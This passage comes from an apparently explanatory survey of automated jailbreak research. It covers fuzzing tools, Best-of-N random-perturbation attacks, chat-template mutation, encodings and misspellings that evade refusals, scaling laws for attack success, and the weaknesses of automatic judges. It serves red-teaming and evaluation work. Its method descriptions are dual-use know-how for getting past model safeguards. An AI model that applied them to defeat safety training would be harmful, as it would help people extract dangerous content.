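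*TurboFuzzLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces results for all three methods on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. On Zephyr 7B, an open model, AutoDAN succeeded on 97.5% of requests, TAP on 83.0% and PAIR on 70.0%. On R2D2, a model trained to resist an attack called GCG, TAP succeeded on 76.5%, PAIR on 57.5% and AutoDAN on only 10.5%. Like AutoDAN, GCG searches for text that makes an agreeing reply more probable, which may be why training against GCG also made AutoDAN less effective.

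Rainbow Teaming, from 2024, looks for a varied set of prompts. It stores them in a grid, with kinds of harmful request along one side and styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, along the other. Each cell holds the best prompt so far for its combination. In every round, a language model rewrites a stored prompt to suit a chosen cell. A judge then compares the target model's replies to the new prompt and the cell's current prompt, and the better prompt stays. Because prompts compete only within a cell, a mediocre misspelling prompt can stay in the grid even if role-play prompts work better. The method is useful to a tester who wants to survey a model's weaknesses, but may be wasteful for someone who needs only one working template.

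### Later fuzzers

Goel and colleagues at Amazon Web Services found GPTFuzzer inefficient in practice. Its templates kept succeeding on the same easy questions, and it tried every template on every question even when the first dozens of attempts had failed. Their program, TurboFuzzLLM, drops a question once any template has worked on it and abandons a template after a run of failures equal to 10% of the questions. With 200 questions and 4,000 queries, GPTFuzzer can test about 20 templates. TurboFuzzLLM abandons a useless template after 20 queries instead of 200.

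TurboFuzzLLM has five new operators. One adds rules that forbid the usual wording of a refusal. Another gives the rewriting model an example of how an earlier seed became one of the ten best templates, with an instruction to make the same change to a different seed. The program also learns which operators work best on the descendants of each original template.

Within the 4,000 queries, TurboFuzzLLM succeeded on 98% of the questions against GPT-4o, compared with 28% for GPTFuzzer, even though the researchers had given GPTFuzzer some of the same improvements, including the rule that drops answered questions. With five times the query limit, GPTFuzzer reached 69%. Against GPT-3.5, both programs reached 100% at about three queries per success, so the refinements made little difference on an easy target.

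Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the program to see which mattered. Success on GPT-4o fell to 54% without the new operators, 76% without the learned selection of templates and operators, and 31% without the rule for abandoning templates. The 31% figure probably overstates the rule's importance, because the program begins by trying the original templates and would use much of its budget on them without the rule. With this opening stage also removed, the rate was 42%.

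*JBFuzz* (Gohil, 2025) instead makes each step as fast as possible. It swaps each word, with a 25% chance, for a synonym of the same part of speech. This produces 389 variants a second, while a language model produced fewer than one. Gohil assumed that developers had already trained their models against published jailbreaks, and so had ChatGPT write new starting templates. These were stories around two themes that had worked well in older jailbreaks, role play and assumed responsibility.

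JBFuzz succeeded on all 100 questions with eight of nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, and on 91 with the ninth, Llama-2. It averaged about seven queries per question. Gohil compares this with the hundreds of queries that LLM-Fuzzer needed, but Yu and colleagues tested LLM-Fuzzer on questions they chose because every starting template had failed on them, and Gohil's set appears to include easier ones.

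The search may have contributed little. JBFuzz doesn't return its variants to the pool, so a success only makes it pick the same starting template more often. On Gemini 2.0, 97% of all attempts counted as successes. On GPT-3.5, picking templates at random also succeeded on every question, though it took 624 attempts in total, compared with 435 when the program favoured templates that had worked before. The new stories probably worked with almost any choice of synonyms.

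### Borrowing another model's refusals

An attacker who can't inspect the target model's internals can inspect another model's instead. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, scored prompts by how strongly they activated the internal signs of refusal in several open models. The models ranked the prompts similarly, with correlations often approaching 0.9. Within a prompt, a few words accounted for most of the effect. In "Could you please give me a bread recipe", for instance, "bread recipe" might account for nearly all of it, so rewording "could you please" would waste a query.

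TriageFuzz uses an open model as a stand-in for the target. It uses the stand-in to find which words contribute most to a refusal, and an attacker model rewrites only those phrases, adjusting the rest just enough to keep the sentence fluent. If every variant fails, GPTFuzzer would discard them all, but TriageFuzz scores them with the stand-in and makes more variants of those with the weakest signs of refusal. A prompt with refusal score s gets a share of the next batch proportional to e^(−s/τ), where τ sets how strongly the program favours low scores. With τ = 0.5 and a batch of ten, three failed prompts with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 would get one, three and six new variants.

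Chen and colleagues compared the tools on HarmBench with at most 25 queries per request:

| Target | GPTFuzzer | TAP | PAIR | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 58% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 52% | 61.5% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 24.5% | 28% | 80.5% |

The advantage held when a Qwen or Mistral model replaced the Llama model as the stand-in, with results on open targets changing by only two to four points. The query count excludes the work done on the stand-in, which runs on the attacker's own computer, where no provider can limit or notice it. Randomly choosing which words to change gave lower success rates on the three targets where the researchers tried it.

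### Mutating the chat template

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the user's words unchanged and alters the formatting around them. Before a chat model reads a message, software wraps it in a chat template (unrelated to a jailbreak template), which marks who is speaking, where each turn ends and where the reply should begin. Anyone who runs an open model can edit this template. TemplateFuzz has one operator for each of the template's five parts: the system message, the earlier conversation, the speaker labels, the markers between turns and the cue for the reply.

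Damaged formatting can make a model produce nonsense, so the program also tests the model on general-knowledge questions with each new chat template. It keeps a template for further mutation only if the success rate is above average and the model still answers those questions about as well as before. On Llama-2-7B, the best template after 100 rounds worked on 95.6% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 74.0% for random choices and 83.3% for a genetic algorithm. On five commercial models, where users can't edit the chat template, the researchers imitated its markers inside an ordinary prompt and reported an average success rate of 90%.

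The same paper also tested GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM, and which of the two came out ahead depended on the test.

| Test | GPTFuzzer | TurboFuzzLLM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 200 questions, 20 queries per question on average | 28% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B, 50 questions, up to 100 queries each | 30% | 66% |
| Twelve open models, 520 questions, five best templates after 100 rounds | 89% | 84% |

The first row comes from Goel and colleagues and the other two from Shen, Xiao and colleagues. TurboFuzzLLM's lower query use matters most when queries are limited, but the last test allowed each method 100 rounds. That test also counted only the five best templates. TurboFuzzLLM drops a question as soon as one template works on it, so it collects many templates that each work on a few of the remaining questions and does little to favor one that works on all of them.

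## Why do variants succeed where the original fails, and how many does it take?

A model may answer a variant because its safety training didn't cover that kind of text, or because the new wording makes an answer more natural than a refusal. Luck also matters, since the same prompt can get a refusal on the first try and an answer on the tenth. The number of tries needed depends heavily on the request. When researchers scrambled the spelling of 159 harmful requests at random, GPT-4o answered half of them within 100 tries each, but still refused about one in nine after 10,000.

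### Gaps in safety training

In 2023 Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations that researchers still use. They call one of them mismatched generalization. A model learns to read many kinds of text from its original training, including Base64, Morse code and rare languages. Safety training uses far fewer examples, and probably few in these unusual forms. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in Base64 without having learned to refuse it in that form.

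Wei and colleagues tested Base64 encoding on 32 harmful requests. GPT-4 answered 3% of them in plain English and 34% when both the request and the reply were in Base64. It answered 9% when only the request was encoded and 6% when only the reply was. They infer that a model's refusal depends partly on what it has written so far, which an encoded reply disguises.

GPT-3.5 answered only 3% of the encoded requests, because it couldn't read Base64 and mostly gave irrelevant replies. GPT-4 had similar trouble with ROT13. An encoding therefore works only on a model that can read it and whose safety training doesn't cover it, so a more capable model can be easier to attack this way than a weaker one.

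The other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, an attacker can tell the model to start its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. Refusals rarely follow such phrases in ordinary text, so the model tends to carry on with an answer. GPT-4 answered 22% of the requests when told to open this way and 6% when told to open with only "Hello!" It answered 25% when the prompt's rules banned the usual wording of a refusal and none when those rules were reversed. The comparison of rules is more convincing, because the difference between openings is only seven answers against two, out of 32 requests.

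Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt in the same tests, even when the request inside was harmless, which suggests that Anthropic had trained it against role play. Yet at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude for each of the 32 requests.

There is some newer evidence, but it is weak. Shida, Imai and Kansa, who work for a security firm, tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). A framing technique used alone worked in one of seven categories of harmful request. Also asking the model to rate its own answer raised that to five, and adding an expert role made no further difference. The researchers conclude that safety training covers single techniques but not combinations. They also suggest that several tasks at once overload the model's reasoning, a different explanation that would produce the same result.

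Outsiders can't check either of Wei's explanations directly on commercial models, because developers don't publish their safety training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the specific reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. Wei's explanations are also so broad that at least one fits almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. They are more useful for suggesting new attacks than for predicting which will work.

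### What misspelling does to a word

A model might read a common word such as "recipe" as a single token but split the misspelling "resipee" into several fragments unrelated to recipes. It can often still infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence, but if safety training has tied refusal to the usual token, the fragments may not trigger a refusal.

Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Code-Mixed Phonetic Perturbations for Red-Teaming LLMs*, tested this with text-message spelling. They rewrote 460 harmful requests as hypothetical scenarios, translated some of the words into Hindi written in Latin letters, and then misspelt the sensitive words phonetically.

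| Model | English | Mixed with Hindi | Mixed and misspelt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6% | 34% | 63% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 24% | 65% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B | 68% | 74% | 68% |

At least 95% of the replies from GPT-4o-mini and Llama that weren't refusals were relevant, so these models could clearly process the misspelt requests. The share was 65% for Gemma and 74% for Mistral, and for these two models adding misspellings made the attack less successful than the Hindi mixture alone. As with Base64, the change helps only if the model can still interpret the result.

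Aswal and Jaiswal estimated how much each token contributed to a refusal in Llama 3 8B. In one English request, the sensitive words contributed strongly, but in the misspelt version the model split them into fragments that contributed little. However, the researchers chose prompts on which misspelling had already worked. Some of the words were also in a different language from the original, so the effect may not come from spelling alone. The fragments may be another kind of text that safety training missed, which would make this finding a more detailed account of mismatched generalization.

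They found a similar pattern in image generation. Google's Nano Banana Pro, which is based on Gemini 3 Pro, produced harmful images for 45% of the English prompts and 65% of the misspelt mixtures. On the older Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the rate fell from 30% for the English prompts to 25% for the mixtures. The model refused the mixtures less often, but Google's separate filter blocked more of the images.

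### Sending the same prompt again

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has calculated. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token, and at temperature 0 it almost never does. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time at its normal temperature, an attacker who sends the request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal.

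Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, half got at least one reply that a language-model judge counted as a success. The temperature was 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models locally.

Repetition helps only if something varies between tries. In an early version of their experiment for *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent a fixed prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The replies were effectively identical, so the researchers had to rerun the whole experiment at temperature 1.

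### Best-of-N jailbreaking

Best-of-N jailbreaking adds random changes to this repetition. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes a text version in which a program shuffles letters within words, changes capitals at random and replaces some characters. "Give me a bread recipe" might become "gIVe Me a braed rECipf". The program sends this to the target, and a judge checks the reply. If the attempt fails, the program makes new random changes to the original request. It stops at the first success or after N tries. Unlike GPTFuzzer, it doesn't use the results of earlier tries to guide later ones.

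Hughes and colleagues ran up to 10,000 tries for each of 159 requests from HarmBench. The attack succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Given each request once, unchanged, Claude answered 0.6% and Gemini none. Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models came within the first 100 tries, by which point the attack had succeeded on 50% of the requests with GPT-4o and 41% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 100-try attack on GPT-4o cost nine dollars for the whole set. The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, but counted incomplete answers as successes if they contained relevant information.

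"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" also sent each request 500 times unchanged to measure how much the random changes added. The figures below for resending are the Best-of-N results divided by the improvement the paper reports.

| Model | Same prompt, 500 times | 500 random variants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 19% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 3% | 56% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% |

The paper's text swaps the GPT-4o and Claude results shown in the table. This appears to be a mistake, because only the table's order fits the results for 100 and 10,000 tries.

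Random changes to the prompt can replace most of the randomness in the model's replies. At temperature 0, resending the same prompt gained almost nothing, but Best-of-N still worked on every model. Its success rate was less than one percentage point lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, and 28 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The program rarely found a prompt that worked reliably. When Hughes and colleagues sent each successful text prompt another 100 times at temperature 1, the prompts worked about 30% of the time on average, from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The original requests succeeded far less often, so some scrambled versions must be much more likely to work than others. But the researchers found no pattern in which versions worked better, and the models couldn't detect a difference either.

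Varying a weak prompt may be less effective than resending a strong one. Zhang and colleagues compared the random spelling changes with a single fixed prompt that presented the request as code to complete. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and no added defences. Depending on the model, the average spelling variant succeeded 4% to 17% of the time, and at least one of 100 variants succeeded on 62% to 92% of the requests. The fixed prompt succeeded on about half of all tries, and within 100 tries it succeeded on 95% to 97% of the requests. In both cases, reporting only the average success rate would make the model look much safer than it is against someone who can keep trying.

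The attack also works on at least one later closed model. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested it on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. With 1,000 tries per request, random text changes succeeded on 93% of the HarmBench requests according to one automatic judge and 89% according to another. The attack had needed 10,000 tries to reach 89% on GPT-4o, but people had checked those successes, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

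Feng and colleagues also compared the random changes with an attack in which a specially trained model writes text to add to the request. The trained model's attack did better on the first try, but the random changes overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 tries, the trained model's attack had reached a success rate of only 72% to 75%. A ranking of attacks based on a single try may therefore be wrong for anyone who can make more tries.

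### Why success grows slowly but steadily

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly follows a power law:

−log(ASR) ≈ aN^(−b)

N is the number of tries, and a and b are constants that depend on the model. The success rate rises faster when b is larger. On GPT-4o, it was 50% after 100 tries and 89% after 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log(0.50) = 0.69 and −log(0.89) = 0.12, so 100 times as many tries reduced the left side by a factor of about six, which makes b about 0.39. Ten times as many tries then reduce the left side by a factor of about 2.4, which gives a success rate of 75% after 1,000 tries and, if the pattern continued, 95% after 100,000.

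This is puzzling, because a single request should follow a different curve. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance that all N tries fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. If every request had a 0.1% chance per try, 1,000 tries per request would succeed on 63% of requests, and 10,000 tries on practically all of them. Now suppose half the requests had a 1% chance per try and the other half had a 0.01% chance.

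| Tries per request | All requests at 0.1% | Half at 1%, half at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 82% |

The mixed set starts faster but finishes more slowly, even though its average chance of success per try is five times as high. Nearly all the easy requests succeed within 500 tries, and further gains then have to come from the hard ones. With only two levels of difficulty, the share of requests that have succeeded almost stops growing between those two stages. A real set has many levels, so as the number of tries increases, some requests are usually just becoming likely to succeed, and the share grows slowly and steadily.

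Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out when the result is a power law. After N tries, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a chance of success per try below about 1/N. If the share of requests with a chance below p is proportional to p^b for small p, then setting p = 1/N shows that the share still unsuccessful falls as N^(−b). When the success rate is close to 100%, −log(ASR) nearly equals this share, which gives the formula above. The exponent b therefore describes how many very hard requests the set contains.

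The Best-of-N data fit this explanation. For each request, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, while the average over all requests followed the slower power law on most models. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success growing faster than any power law. Every request to that model succeeded within the limit, so no extremely hard requests slowed the average. Hughes and colleagues also found that the same requests tended to be hard for most models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

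### What a small sample can predict

Running 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so testers would like to predict the result from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points on text. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

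Assuming that each request's measured success rate stays the same makes the forecast too low, because requests that never succeeded in the sample get a rate of zero. In the mixed set above, 37% of the easy requests and 99% of the hard ones would fail all 100 tries. The forecast would therefore level off at about 32% of requests, although 82% would succeed at least once in 10,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit the distribution to the number of successes for each request in n tries. This gives an estimate of α, which plays the same role as b, and they predict the result for a larger number N like this:

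share still failing after N tries ≈ share still failing after n tries × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests still fail after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 16% should still fail after 1,000. Across three attacks, two models and two judges, predictions for 1,000 tries based on samples of 100 were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the obvious method.

A forecast like this depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because a small sample contains almost no information about the hardest requests. Suppose the hard half of the mixed set had a 0.0001% chance of success per try instead of 0.01%. After 100 tries, the overall success rate would be 31.7% instead of 32.2%, a difference of less than one request in a set of 159, which is too small to detect reliably. After 10,000 tries, it would be 50.5% instead of 82%.

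In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the power law itself is wrong. In experiments on small open models, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli's alternative assumes that extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law requires. Using samples of up to 100 variants per request, it predicted the share of requests that would still fail after up to 10,000 variants, with a typical error of about 23% of that share. The beta method was off by 66% on one model and 95% on the other. Most of these tests added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's letters, so the results may not fully apply to attacks through an ordinary chat window.

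The size of the test set can also change the shape of the curve. Once only the hardest request remains, it alone determines the average, and the remaining failures decline exponentially. Biroli found this in a set of 400 requests, and smaller samples from that set reached this point sooner. A sudden acceleration near the end of a test may therefore mean only that the tester has run out of hard requests.

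Even a good forecast applies only to the attack, model, judge and kind of request it was based on. The judge's occasional errors add up over thousands of tries, and a provider may cut off an account long before it has sent 10,000 prompts.

### What a successful answer is worth

A model that agrees to answer may still answer badly, especially if it has to decode the question first. When Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, 31 of the final Vicuna replies they reviewed just translated the request back into English. A judge that checks only for refusals would count these replies as successes.

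*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) tested whether jailbreaks make models less capable. A poor answer from a safety-trained model may be a partial refusal, so the researchers also used a model without safety training, which answers forbidden questions even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that made a safety-trained model more willing to answer tended to make this model's answers worse. They also made a safety-trained model worse at answering harmless questions.

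*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) gives the loss a name and a formula:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy counts only the replies in which the model gave an answer, so refusals don't affect it. If a model normally gets 80% of baking questions right but only 60% when a jailbreak is needed to make it answer, the tax is 25%. The researchers measured the tax with questions that have known answers, such as school mathematics problems, after instructing a model to refuse them.

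Jailbreaks reduce accuracy less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning. One reason is that stronger models are better at decoding. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku could not, and accuracy was closely related to whether a model had decoded the question correctly. Role play and similar jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model above Haiku.

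This bears out a suggestion in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) that attacks using ciphers and rare languages would become more dangerous as models learned to handle such text. The paper found that these attacks often got past refusals but produced poor answers. A later model may therefore give useful answers to an encoded prompt that earlier models answered poorly.

Longer jailbreaks and harder questions still cause larger losses. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss across all models of 22% on questions that required the most reasoning and 12% on those that mostly required recall. They used the best of ten ways of asking for each jailbreak, so an attacker who didn't search for the best wording would probably lose more. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model can write a long set of instructions without mistakes. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, a version of Opus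 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average.

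## How do testers know that a variant succeeded?

A search can produce thousands of replies, so testers usually have a program judge them and then have people check the ones it marks as successes. Automatic judges make mistakes, and these may make up a larger share of the reported successes the longer a search runs.

### What counts as a success

Yu and colleagues sort replies into four grades. Suppose the target refuses questions about bread, and a prompt asks it to answer as an old baker.

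| Grade | What the target does | Success? |
|---|---|---|
| Full refusal | Declines, perhaps with a reason | No |
| Partial refusal | Plays the old baker but gives no recipe | No |
| Partial compliance | Gives the recipe along with a warning | Yes |
| Full compliance | Gives the recipe without a warning | Yes |

The grades leave open what to do with a recipe that is incomplete or wrong, and researchers treat such replies differently.

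### Five kinds of judge

The simplest judge looks for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives an example of how this fails. A model asked for an advertisement encouraging children to eat laundry detergent wrote a safety warning to parents instead, and the judge recorded a success because the warning contained no stock refusal phrase. The judge can also miss a real success if the target model apologises and then complies.

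A moderation filter estimates whether a text contains harmful content, not whether the variant succeeded. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a reply can be offensive without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

Testers can judge replies with a trained classifier, which is a model fine-tuned on replies that people have labelled. A general-purpose language model can also judge replies if it is given the request, the reply and instructions. Researchers measure the other methods against human judgments, but people are slow and sometimes disagree.

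Yu and colleagues compared four automatic methods with their own classifier in 2023, using 1,540 ChatGPT replies that they had labelled by hand.

| Judge | Accuracy | Real successes it caught | Failures it wrongly passed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | Under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 minutes |
| ChatGPT | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 minutes |
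| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 87 minutes |
| Their classifier | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 seconds |

The figures imply that about 35% of the replies were real successes, so a judge that called every reply a failure would have been right about 65% of the time. The first two methods barely beat that. The classifier had an advantage, because Yu and colleagues had trained it on other ChatGPT replies to the same 77 templates, with only the questions being different.

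### How newer judges perform

Mu tested six judges from recent research, using two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each, did best on both sets. For a bread recipe, the sub-questions might cover the ingredients, the quantities and the baking time. JADES judged 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second correctly, and counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. Those error rates are higher than the 2.7% from 2023, but Mu's sets covered a wider range of attacks, and the second contained no outright refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge.

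JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right on 85.5% of the second set. Only 73 of the 330 replies were successes, so labeling every reply a failure would have been right 78% of the time. More than a third of the replies the judge labeled successes were failures. Five of the six judges used the same underlying language model, so most of the differences between them came from their methods.

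The choice of judge model matters too. Davis and colleagues ran I-GCG, a successor to the GCG attack, and had three small models each judge the results in three ways. The first was a plain yes-or-no question, and the second was the StrongREJECT scoring guide, which covers whether the target refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. The third was their own method, the reconstruction game.

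| Judging method | Qwen 3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | 6% | 10% | 88% |
| StrongREJECT scoring guide | 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Reconstruction game | 48% | 36% | 42% |

With the yes-or-no question, the reported attack success rate ranged from 6% to 88%, depending on the judge. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in the attack, because each judge was also used in its own run of the search. Larger judges may be more consistent, but Davis and colleagues didn't test any.

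In the reconstruction game, the judge is a language model that first sees only the reply and infers what request it would answer. The model then writes five decoys, similar requests for something slightly different. In each of five comparisons, it is shown the original request and decides whether the reconstruction, a decoy or neither matches it. The reply counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. A refusal gives the model nothing to reconstruct, even if it repeats the question. The method almost never counted a refusal as a success, but it missed many real successes, so it suits testers who would rather underestimate a weakness than report a false one.

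*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labeled 6,642 of the replies that a version of StrongREJECT had counted as successes, and found only 1,437, or 22%, harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges did little better than chance.

This doesn't contradict Mu's results, because every reply in the study had already passed one judge, which removed the obvious refusals and left the misleading replies. The study therefore shows how poorly one automatic judge can check replies that another has marked as successes, which testers need to know after a large search.

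### False successes in a large search

If a judge mistakes 2.7% of failed attempts for successes, 500 failed attempts produce about 14 false successes (500 × 0.027 = 13.5). If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.973⁵⁰⁰, or nearly 100%. That chance is already about 50% after 25 failed attempts. A search that stops at the first "success" may therefore report a weakness that doesn't exist.

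The figure of 14 assumes only that 2.7% is the right average for these replies. The calculated chance of at least one false success also assumes that the judge's errors are independent, which is doubtful because the variants in a search resemble each other. A judge that wrongly passes one story about a ship's galley may pass the next ten for the same reason, while another search may produce no false successes.

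The average false-positive rate can also be wrong for a particular model. Yu and colleagues measured 2.7% on ChatGPT's replies, but the rate on Llama-2 was much lower in GPTFuzzer's own results. In the run that started with templates that had never worked, the judge passed 21 of about 16,500 replies. Even if all 21 were mistakes, the rate was only about 0.13%. Llama-2's refusals may have been easier to recognise.

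A search can also raise the error rate by building on its false successes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the replies people examined didn't become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed.

The share of reported successes that are real depends heavily on how often the attack works. With the error rates of Yu and colleagues' classifier, it would be:

| Attempts that really succeed | Reported successes that are real |
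|---|---|
| 35% | 95% |
| 5% | 65% |
| 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

A judge that works well on an easy target can be nearly useless on a hard one, even if its error rates stay the same.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how to measure the strength of a finding as evidence. If a test has probability ε of reporting a weakness that doesn't exist, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the weakness is real by 1/ε. For a single prompt and a judge with a 2.7% error rate, that factor is 37. But ε has to cover the whole procedure. A search with 500 chances to be wrong has an ε close to 1, so its first reported success is very weak evidence until someone checks it.

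### Confirming a success

Requiring a second judge with the same error rate to agree would reduce the 14 false successes to an average of 0.4, provided that its mistakes were unrelated to the first judge's. If it repeated half of the first judge's mistakes, seven would remain. The second figure may be closer to the truth, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Requiring two judges to agree also loses some real successes.

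High agreement between judges can also be misleading when they give nearly every reply the same verdict. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three language models to judge whether a small model had failed at ordinary tasks. Two of them agreed on 87% of the replies, but one had voted "fail" 97% of the time and the other 90%, so they would have agreed about that often by chance. The same thing can happen in jailbreak tests when nearly every reply is a refusal.

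Human reviewers should check the variant as well as the reply. When Moshood and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, three researchers confirmed only 19 of the 312 flagged cases. In 159 of the others, the variant had lost the original's harmful intent. If a program changes "Give me a bread recipe" to "Give me a bread review", the target will answer, and a judge may record the helpful reply as a success.

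Variants that had lost the original intent were rare before the test. In a sample of 150 variants from the whole set, 89% had kept the intent, compared with 28% of the flagged variants. The models were much more likely to answer variants that had become harmless, so checking a random sample in advance would have given false reassurance.

Sending the prompt again doesn't solve this problem, because a harmless question gets an answer every time. Moshood and colleagues sent every flagged variant four more times, and the judges marked about 80% of the new replies as compliant. Repetition is more useful when the judge's mistakes vary from one reply to the next, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

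When there are too many successes to check, a tester can label a sample and multiply the reported ASR by the share that proves real. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, this moved Best-of-N from the highest ASR of the attacks tested to the lowest. (Hughes and colleagues' hand-checked results don't need this correction.)

Choosing difficult cases for the sample also helps. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers picked prompts on which their judge had rated two similar models differently. They agreed with 91% of its verdicts on whether a reply was unsafe. Checking only the reported successes won't reveal real ones that the judge missed. People also make mistakes, and Moshood and colleagues' three researchers reached only moderate agreement beyond chance on the flagged cases.

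### Why success rates from different papers are hard to compare

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for GCG. The study counted the new attack as successful on a request if any of 392 replies succeeded, but GCG had only one reply per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%, so the reported rates don't show which attack is better.

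Chouldechova and colleagues also tested plain requests with no jailbreak. They sent 160 requests from another study to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in that study had scored 88%. The judges weren't identical, but an attack that gets 50 tries should have to beat the same plain request sent 50 times.

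A test set can include requests that don't violate the providers' rules. The same 160 requests included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscriptions to adult websites work, which no reasonable reading of the rules would prohibit. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A high ASR on such a set may mean only that the model answers reasonable questions.

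Using the same judge for every model doesn't make the results comparable either. If s is the true success rate, h is the share of real successes that the judge catches and f is the share of failures that it wrongly passes, then on average

reported ASR = h × s + f × (1 − s)

Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models. On the first model, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks as successes but also mislabels 16% of failed attacks as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. The judge is 80% accurate on both models, but its labels give an attack success rate of 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model and attack.

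Researchers also disagree about what counts as an answer. Bugnot and colleagues required a reply to be unsafe and to satisfy the original request. Labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work, as long as the model had tried to comply. A reply to a dangerous request that left out an essential step might therefore fail the first test but would pass the second.

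Finally, a paper may report only its best variant. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure of how unusual that variant is:

variant sensitivity = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

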